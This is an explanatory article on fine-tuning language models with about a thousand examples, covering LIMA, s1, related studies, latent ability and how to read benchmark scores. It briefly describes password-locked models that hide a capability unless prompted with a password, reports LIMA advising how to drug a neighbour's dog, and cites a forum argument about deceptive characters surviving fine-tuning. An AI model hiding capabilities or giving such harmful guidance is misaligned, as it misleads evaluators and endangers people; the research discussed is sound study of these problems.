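# Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples: what it unlocks in language models, and when more data helps

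## What are fine-tuning and latent ability?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of text chosen for a purpose.

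That smaller set can contain only about a thousand examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 prompts and responses and got an assistant that people sometimes preferred to leading commercial ones. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 worked solutions to get a model to reason at length through competition mathematics. A thousand examples seem far too few to teach mathematics, and the researchers concluded that the abilities were already in the model and only had to be brought out. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what fine-tuning does to a model and what it could mean for a model to have an ability it does not show.

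### Training on examples

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style, since both patterns are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into a usable assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual recipe as starting with instruction tuning on example prompts and responses. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

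An instruct model is one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. LIMA started from a base model, but s1 and LIMO, another 2025 study of reasoning, started from instruct models, so their examples added to whatever post-training the developer had done.

The examples enter through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each one is a prompt paired with a response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as an average over all the examples. Each example contributes the sum

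$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \cdots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss over vastly more text, but SFT normally leaves the prompt out of the loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) splits the log-probability of the whole sequence into $\log \Pr(x) + \log \Pr(y \mid x)$ and sets the first term to zero, so SFT doesn't train the model to write users' questions.

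Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and an end-of-turn marker. Suppose a base model assigns them probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05. The probability of "Paris" is only 0.10 because much of the probability goes to other continuations, such as another quiz question. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 5.99. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, the loss falls to 0.26.

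That drop can happen without the model learning any geography. If "Paris" was already far more likely than "Lyon" or "Berlin" among the possible one-word answers, training only made the model more likely to give a one-word answer and stop. But the loss would fall in the same way if the model had never seen the fact before and learned it from this example. We can't distinguish the two cases from the loss alone, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting LIMA and its successors.

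An epoch is one pass through all the examples, and researchers with little data run many epochs. Zhou and colleagues ran 15, then chose by hand a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They did this because perplexity, a measure calculated directly from the loss, did not correlate with the quality of the answers.

The 1,000 fine-tuning examples contain roughly 750,000 tokens, about nine tenths of them in the responses. Meta had pretrained the base model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or nearly two million for each token of fine-tuning data. Even counting the repeats over ten epochs of fine-tuning, the ratio is close to 190,000 to one. This is suggestive but proves little on its own, because examples that all push a model's behaviour in the same direction can change it by much more than their share of the text.

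People wrote LIMA's responses, but Muennighoff and colleagues used distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). They had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model solve each question and kept both its written working and its answer. Written working used as a training example is called a reasoning trace. Distillation makes it less clear that the student had the ability all along, because the teacher's text also contains the teacher's methods.

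A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It may take only a few lines, but a long chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens and includes checking and backtracking. In one short sample from s1, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" letter by letter and gets two. When the researchers block the end of the reasoning and add the word "Wait", the model rereads the question, recounts and gets three. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a longer text gives it room for more intermediate steps.

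### Ability that does not show

A colleague who sits silently through a meeting in Portuguese may not know the language, or she may speak it well and not have been asked anything. If she replies fluently when someone asks her a question in Portuguese, she already knew the language, because nobody learns a language in the time it takes to hear a question. If she can reply only after six months of lessons, the lessons probably taught her.

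Cognitive science distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is using it on a particular occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bilingual person who mostly speaks one language. A test score measures performance. Language models once did badly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and then did much better when researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the low scores had understated what the models could do.

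A latent ability is one that a model does not show when prompted in the ordinary way but does show after a small intervention. Elicitation means bringing out such an ability rather than teaching the model something new.

Park and colleagues also watched a latent ability form. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but never small blue ones. At a certain point in training, the model still failed when asked for a small blue circle, but the researchers could get the right picture by directly altering its internal representations. The ordinary request began to work only substantially later. These were toy models producing images 32 pixels wide, and the researchers hypothesize that the same happens in generative models more broadly.

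*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines what it means for a language model to have a capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know the prompt that would bring it out. A low score therefore never proves that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

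This definition covers only abilities that prompting can bring out. The claims about LIMA and s1 need a wider definition that also includes abilities a little fine-tuning can bring out. The dictionary problem is harder under that definition, since a thousand examples might bring out an ability the model already had or supply one it lacked.

Greenblatt and colleagues got around the problem by creating models with a known hidden ability. They trained the models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, with no password, was often enough to restore the full ability. So a handful of examples can elicit an ability that a model already has, but a jump in the score after a handful of examples doesn't prove that the ability was there beforehand.

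### What small sets of examples could do before LIMA

Zhou and colleagues expected a small set to be enough partly because of an earlier result. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied when more examples could substitute for a bigger model. They fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks.

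The effect of adding training examples depended on the task's format. In BoolQ, the model reads a passage and answers yes or no. Going from 32 examples to 128 raised the 800-million-parameter T5's score from 65.0 to 77.0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger and had only a few examples in its prompt, scored 77.5 percent. In TriviaQA, the model answers factual questions without a passage. The same T5 scored 12.0 percent with 32 examples and 10.7 percent with 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent.

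To test whether the format was responsible, rather than another difference between the datasets, Kirstain and colleagues put the same questions in more than one form. On one set, going from 32 to 2,048 examples raised the largest T5's score from 64.2 to 75.4 points when it could choose among candidate answers, but only from 14.7 to 17.5 when it could not. They attribute this to strategies, such as elimination, that a model can reuse across questions when there are few possible answers. For example, a model asked to pick the capital of Micronesia from four cities can rule out Rome and Tokyo, but without options it needs to have seen the name Palikir in training.

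This fits LIMA's view that facts come from pretraining and that a small number of examples can teach a model how to use them. It is weaker support for the idea that a thousand examples are enough. On SQuAD 2, where the model finds answers in a passage, the 800-million-parameter T5 scored 39.4, 55.3, 70.5 and 78.9 with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, and its score was still rising at the largest of these sizes.

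### The tests and how to read them

Most of the evidence on small fine-tuning sets consists of scores on a few tests.

- **AIME 2024** is the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong US high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median entrant solves four to six of the 15 problems on a paper.
- **MATH500** is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty.
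- **GSM8K** is much easier, and consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The set keeps only questions that experts answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right.
- **IFEval** tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
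- **Human preference comparison** has no answer key. In LIMA's version, annotators saw one prompt with two models' responses and marked the better one, or neither. Two crowd workers agreed 82 percent of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. The method measures what readers like, which overlaps with correctness but is a different thing.

On the tests with an answer key, the usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. Since most models choose their tokens partly at random, careful testers run each problem several times and average. With $N$ problems, $n$ attempts at each and $c_i$ correct attempts at problem $i$,

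$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}.$$

A problem that the model solves in five of eight attempts thus counts for 0.625. The related measure pass@k gives full credit if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can reach the answer but not reliably, which is one form of latent ability. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses produce the same pattern. AIME scores are based on only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a lead of almost seven points may come down to two problems.

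The scores in this literature date from 2023 to 2026, and the earlier ones are far below the best current scores. The s1 model's 57 percent on AIME 2024 and 60 percent on GPQA Diamond were strong results for an open model in early 2025. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 98 percent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers combined, the top score in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026). Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the exam on new models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports a perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the 2026 papers. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 percent, compared with 65 percent for experts with PhDs. The older scores are still useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on its thousand examples.

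## What did LIMA show with 1,000 instruction examples?

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", to find out how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from the training afterwards. Their answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the ways of writing it learned from the web. On this view, fine-tuning mostly makes a base model stick to patient explanations rather than quiz sheets or threads of jokes.

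The corollary in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" is that if alignment is largely about style, developers can tune a pretrained model "sufficiently" with "a rather small set of examples". The experiment tests this corollary. Failure would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis, but success could also mean that the examples taught the model something new. The corollary also doesn't specify what counts as "sufficiently", and much of the later argument about LIMA is over what that word should mean.

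### The examples and the training

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied widely and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from community websites and wrote or edited the other 250 by hand.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
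| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, lightly edited | 50 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities on subjects from programming to cooking. The researchers sampled the communities fairly evenly so that programming did not dominate. They took the highest-scoring questions and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the response. Reddit users often vote for wit over helpfulness, so the researchers picked stories and poems from the site by hand.

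LIMA's researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves. They often acknowledged the question before answering it, because they had found in early experiments that a consistent format improved the model. Thirteen of these prompts were toxic or malicious, and the responses refused all or part of the request and explained why. The last 50 examples came from an existing collection of language tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, with one example per task.

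The 200 wikiHow articles are one-fifth of the examples but supply about half of the response tokens. Since the loss adds up over tokens, how-to writing with headings and steps probably influenced the model more than its share of the examples suggests.

Training used batches of 32 examples, so the 15 epochs took about 470 parameter updates. Perplexity was a misleading guide to which version of the model to keep. It rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples as training went on, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data. But ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose too, and the same thing happened with smaller LLaMA models. Perhaps the model was settling into one way of answering and so gave less probability to the many other wordings in the held-out answers. The researchers instead chose a version by hand, using 50 development prompts.

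### How LIMA compared with other assistants

The test had 300 prompts. Seventy came from Reddit's r/AskReddit, and a group of the researchers wrote the other 230. A different group had written the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in contact and that their prompts show some shared assumptions. Each model answered each prompt once, and crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's.

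Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B shared its base model. The researchers made it by fine-tuning the same LLaMA on Stanford's 52,000 Alpaca examples. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from human judgements of the answers. Bard, Claude and GPT-4 were the assistants that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offered in April 2023.

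| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues added the first two columns to get the share of cases in which raters found LIMA's answer as good as or better than the other model's. That share was 43 percent against GPT-4, 58 percent against Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003. But raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of cases, more than three times as often as they preferred LIMA's. Results were similar when GPT-4 replaced the human raters, and it chose LIMA's answer over its own 19 percent of the time.

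LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could be due to chance. It won on about 132 prompts and lost on about 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap that wide a little under one time in ten. The win over Alpaca is much clearer, and that comparison is the fairest because both models have the same base model. But their training sets differ in authorship and style as well as size. The win therefore shows that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can beat 52,000 less carefully chosen ones, but not how much another 51,000 careful examples would have helped.

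Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 50 percent excellent and 38 percent acceptable, and failed the other 12 percent. Most of these prompts resembled a training example in format, so the researchers collected 20 that did not. LIMA wrote a stand-up routine attacking a power company when asked for one. When asked to order a pizza, it explained that it couldn't place the order and gave instructions for using the restaurant's website. Four of the 20 answers failed, compared with six of the original 50, but the samples are too small to show whether unfamiliar formats are harder.

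On 30 potentially sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it named a drug and gave guidelines for using it. The thirteen refusals in the training data seem to have generalized better to openly harmful requests than to ones where the user only implied the harm.

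### Varying the data

Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to find out which properties of the examples mattered. They used at least 2,000 examples because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

Filtered Stack Exchange data gave an average grade of 3.83. Without the filters, the grade fell to 3.33, which the researchers attribute to lower quality. wikiHow data gave 3.49, which they attribute to a lack of variety, since every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. They acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways. When they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, the grade stayed flat.

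This last result is the paper's most direct evidence that quantity doesn't matter, but it comes from one data source, one small model and one automated grader. The grading instructions cover relevance, clarity, completeness, detail and insight, and they reserve the top grade for answers that use devices such as headings and bullet points. None of the six grade descriptions mentions correctness, so a model could have learned thousands of facts from the extra 30,000 examples without its grade changing. The quality result has a similar weakness, because the filters selected for length and impersonal style as well as for votes.

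Two other experiments better support the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities. LIMA's training data contained only single questions and answers, yet the model referred back to earlier turns in ten live conversations. In six of them, however, it stopped following the user's instructions within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 example dialogues and trained a new version from the original LLaMA. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Ten conversations is a small sample, and the people who built the model graded the replies, but the change is large.

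In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that an early version of LIMA answered many questions well but often ignored instructions about the structure of the answer. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote a general business summary. They then added only six examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with three specified sections. The new version wrote the marketing plan with all five headings in order, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

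LLaMA must have learned to write about target audiences and advertising budgets from the web, since six examples could hardly have taught it that. The examples made it more likely to treat a list of requested parts as an outline. This is the clearest case of elicitation in the paper, but the appendix gives only two sample outputs and no failure rates. The case also concerns format, where the hypothesis was already most plausible.

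### Is preference the right measure?

The forum post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* criticised the inference from these results to the hypothesis. Its main objection was that LIMA had no benchmark scores. It argued that people want to know whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write working code, and that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to either. In *All of Cleo Nardo's Comments + Replies*, Nardo raised the same doubt about the 43 percent figure, giving law exams and bug-free code as examples of what matters.

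The post's author also objected to counting ties as successes, and estimated what the raters would have chosen if they'd had to pick a side. The estimate assumes that the strength of a rater's preference follows a normal distribution and that the rater reports a tie when the preference is too weak. If $a$ is the share of prompts that LIMA won and $b$ the share that it lost, its estimated share without ties is

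$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a) + \Phi^{-1}(1-b)}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Against GPT-4, $a = 0.18$ and $b = 0.57$, which gives 29 percent. The other estimates are 34 percent against Claude, 45 against Bard, 54 against DaVinci003 and 64 against Alpaca. On these figures LIMA beat the two weaker rivals and lost to the three commercial assistants.

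Another of the post's objections is that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make harmful or false answers rare, and an average preference score barely registers rare failures. A chatbot that gave slightly better answers 90 percent of the time and abused the user the other 10 percent could still win LIMA's comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested the safety of LIMA alone, mostly with their own prompts. Without the rivals' scores on the same 30 prompts, we can't tell whether LIMA's 80 percent is good.

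The post ends by arguing, more speculatively, that fine-tuning on good answers can't rule out bad behaviour later. The web contains text by deceptive people who behave well until it suits them not to, and a small set of good answers could come from such a character or from an honest one. One commenter replied that the hypothesis was never about ruling out bad behaviour. The author answered that the corollary refers to tuning a model "sufficiently", but conceded that the researchers might regard 80 percent safe responses as sufficient.

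Another commenter thought the critique "a bit overstated". Benchmark questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly made, so human judgement may often be the better measure. GPT-4 was also the best model available, which made it a demanding comparison for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. A third commenter noted that two of the benchmarks in the post measure capabilities that alignment training rarely improves. One was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to history.

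That last reply shows why benchmarks would have been useful. If knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, LIMA, Alpaca and the base LLaMA should all score similarly on MMLU once each can follow the question format. The post is right that Zhou and colleagues didn't check this. But the lack of benchmark results isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false, and the post offers no measurements of its own.

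### Style without new knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured both preference and benchmark scores for the same models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users posted online. Their largest training set had 150 million tokens, about 200 times as many as LIMA's.

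About 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They judged roughly 70 percent of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Their ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added data, much as the grades did in LIMA's quantity experiment.

However, scores on the Natural Questions benchmark, which tests factual knowledge, fell after fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter version from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on MMLU and a programming test did not improve.

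Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to the models having learned to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83 percent for ChatGPT when asked the same question again. In one example, a user asks how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another. The imitation model's answer has the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but its content is completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise can easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

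This considerably weakens LIMA's main evidence. If a model can get raters to prefer it by adopting the style of a good assistant, and can learn that style from little data, then a model trained on a small dataset would do well in a preference study whether or not further training could make it more capable.

The same results nevertheless support LIMA's hypothesis. Two hundred times as much data added almost nothing to what the models knew, while benchmark scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains it to extract knowledge it already has.

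In one experiment, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on these raised the smaller LLaMA's score on that benchmark from 17 to 22 and the larger's from 20 to 27. The new examples may have taught the models some facts that the test also covers, or how to give the short, exact answers it requires. The drop after conversational training, which the researchers attributed to a conflict between chat-style data and the benchmarks, gives some support to the second explanation.

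### Small sets on benchmarks

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) started with the 52,002 Alpaca examples, many of which contain wrong or irrelevant answers. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. On four collections of test prompts, GPT-4 rated LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters higher when they were trained on this subset than on the full set. Three human judges also favored the subset. On 160 prompts, they preferred the 13-billion-parameter model trained on it 63 times and the one trained on the full set 33 times, with 64 ties.

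A random subset of the same size did worse, so the gain came from the filtering. But Chen and colleagues also trained on random thirds and two-thirds of the filtered examples, and the full set of about 9,000 did best on all four test collections. Matching the full Alpaca data took about 6,000 good examples. This conflicts with LIMA's finding that extra good examples make no difference beyond 2,000. Alpaca's responses come from a language model and LIMA's from forum users, so perhaps each Alpaca example carries less information about how to answer well. Selecting by accuracy may not be the best rule, since keeping the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses later worked better.

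Filtering made little difference on benchmarks. Models trained on the filtered set scored higher than those trained on the full set on three of the four, by less than a point each. They scored about two points lower on MMLU (38.8 against 40.9 for the smaller model and 46.1 against 47.9 for the larger). This could be because the discarded examples contained some useful knowledge or gave more practice with short factual answers.

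In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) used LIMA's data and came closest to the experiment requested in the forum post. They fine-tuned two base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and on much larger sets called Instruct, which contain mainly short questions and answers from standard language tasks. They scored the models on 34 benchmarks and used GPT-4 to compare the answers the models gave to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

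LIMA's examples improved both base models' benchmark scores, but the Instruct sets improved them more. Dataset size explained little of the difference. For MPT-30B, 1,000 examples drawn at random from Instruct gave the same average benchmark score as all 56,200. MPT-7B needed 5,000 examples to match the score from its full set of 59,300.

| Fine-tuning data for MPT-30B | Average benchmark score | GPT-4 prefers it to the LIMA-only model |
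|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | Lower than with Instruct | – |
| Instruct, 1,000 random examples | Same as with all of Instruct | 20.5% |
| Instruct, all 56,200 examples | Highest, along with the random 1,000 | 39.3% |
| LIMA and 1,000 Instruct examples | Very close to all of Instruct | 46.7% |

The benchmark scores fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well. If the extra 55,200 examples had taught the model much that the 34 benchmarks test, its score should have gone up. The scores also show that "a rather small set" must contain the right kind of example, since LIMA's thousand didn't bring out everything that Instruct's thousand did.

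The preference column supports the corollary less. Against the same LIMA-only opponent, the model with all of Instruct won almost twice as often as the one with 1,000 examples. So more data of the same kind helped with open-ended answers but made no difference on the benchmarks. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't check whether GPT-4 was just choosing longer answers. They note that the LIMA models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models on prompts from Instruct's test set, so its preference for them doesn't depend on LIMA's choice of questions.

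Combining the two small sets gave most of the benefits of both. With 2,000 examples in total, MPT-30B scored very close to the model trained on the full Instruct set on the benchmark, and did almost as well as the LIMA-only model in GPT-4's comparisons. MPT-7B, trained on 5,000 Instruct examples plus LIMA's, also came close to the full-set benchmark score, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the LIMA-only model's 65.1 percent of the time.

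## How did s1 get long reasoning from 1,000 examples?

LIMA's evidence came mostly from people's preferences, which a model can win by adopting the style of a good assistant. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on problems with an answer key, including AIME problems, so its gains can't come just from sounding as if it is checking its work. The main weakness of the s1 results is that the largest gains are on a test with only 30 problems.

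### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science Olympiads, law-school entrance tests, crosswords and probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams. Gemini wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The researchers also removed questions that shared an eight-word sequence with any test question.

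The s1 team lost about 5,000 questions to errors in the connection to Gemini, leaving 54,116. They then removed badly formatted questions, such as those that referred to missing images, which left 51,581. To find the difficult ones, they had two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempt each question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. They dropped every question that either model solved, leaving 24,496. The larger Qwen was also the model they were about to fine-tune, so the filter partly targeted that model's own weaknesses.

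Claude then sorted the questions into subjects such as geometry and quantum theory. To build the dataset s1K, a program picked a subject at random, picked one question from it, and repeated this until it had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects. Within a subject, it picked the question with the longest trace about half the time, the next longest about a quarter of the time, and so on.

However, the researchers skipped this random draw for 384 of the 1,000 examples and took them directly from sources they considered high-quality: Gemini's correct solutions to old AIME and GPQA questions, and its long correct solutions to problems from MATH, the collection behind MATH500. None of these questions appears in the tests, but more than a third of s1K comes from the same three families as the tests, compared with 22 percent of the full pool.

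Claude graded only 53.6 percent of the final answers in s1K as correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the examples to capture the reasoning process more than the correct result. The 384 examples picked directly had to have correct answers. If the two versions of Claude used for grading agreed, only about 150 of the other 616 answers were correct, or one in four.

### Training and results

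The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K for five epochs, or 315 parameter updates. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours, while training on the full pool took 394 GPU hours. The thousand examples in s1K contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples.

The examples partly taught the model when to stop thinking and answer. When the researchers cut the training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74 percent of them lost their ending, including the answer. The resulting model used an average of 20,721 thinking tokens on each AIME problem and solved 30 percent of them. With complete examples, it used an average of 6,984 and solved 50 percent, although its scores on the other two tests rose by a point or less.

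| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 15, and a separate technique called budget forcing raised it to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. That figure is relative, and the gap on AIME was 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. On GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, o1-preview scored well above s1.

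### How budget forcing works

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons about a problem, without further training. The fine-tuned model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker as soon as the model reaches its token limit, and the model gives the best answer it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program replaces the marker with "Wait" when the model is about to write it, and the model continues from there.

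In the "raspberry" example, the model first counted two r's because it left out one of the two adjacent r's when spelling the word. After "Wait", it found the third r, and its final answer attributed the mistake to reading too quickly. "Wait" doesn't indicate whether the model has made a mistake, or where, so adding it could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

The gains on AIME flatten at six forced continuations. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and the reasoning must also fit within the model's context window. The choice of word made little difference. With two continuations, "Wait" gave 53.3 percent on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word each gave 50.0 percent, one problem fewer.

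Muennighoff and colleagues also tried asking for a certain reasoning length in the prompt, but the model could not count its own tokens reliably, and when asked to use fewer steps it wrote longer ones. They also tried resampling each answer until its reasoning fit under a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that reasoning usually stays short when the model picks a good approach immediately, and grows long when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack.

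### How much can 30 problems show?

Suppose a model solves half of all AIME-style problems. Its score on one exam will differ from 50 percent by chance, depending on which problems the exam contains. With $N$ problems and a true success rate of $p$, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09,$$

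or about 9 points. A score of 50 percent is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 68 percent. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 problems.

Comparisons between two models on the same exam can be more precise, because both tend to fail on the hardest problems and only the problems where their results differ count. With budget forcing, the model solved two more problems on AIME 2024. Even if it lost none, chance alone would make both changes improvements one time in four, if each were equally likely to be for better or worse. The gain from fine-tuning is much more certain, mainly because the model solved 43 more problems than before on MATH500, a difference of more than four standard errors.

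The scores also vary between runs. Muennighoff and colleagues had s1 always choose the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. But small numerical differences, for example from processing more questions at once, sometimes changed a single token after thousands of identical ones, and the model ended with a different answer. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine smaller models 20 times each with random sampling. They found a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs and recommend averaging at least ten runs on AIME. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), even two sets of five runs can disagree.

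More runs give a better estimate of how well a model does on these 30 problems, but they don't add problems to the exam or remove differences caused by testing software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the s1 project with two programs, its AIME score was 22.2 percent with one and 17.7 percent with the other. A gap of three or four points between two published AIME scores is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

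### Did the choice of examples matter?

Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1K with four other training sets. 1K-random contains 1,000 examples chosen at random from those that passed the quality checks, 1K-diverse contains 1,000 spread evenly across subjects, 1K-longest contains the 1,000 with the longest traces, and 59K-full contains the whole pool. The brackets show the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from s1K, in points.

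| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K-random | 36.7 (−27 to −3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1K-diverse | 26.7 (−40 to −10) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 1K-longest | Lower than s1K (−37 to 0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
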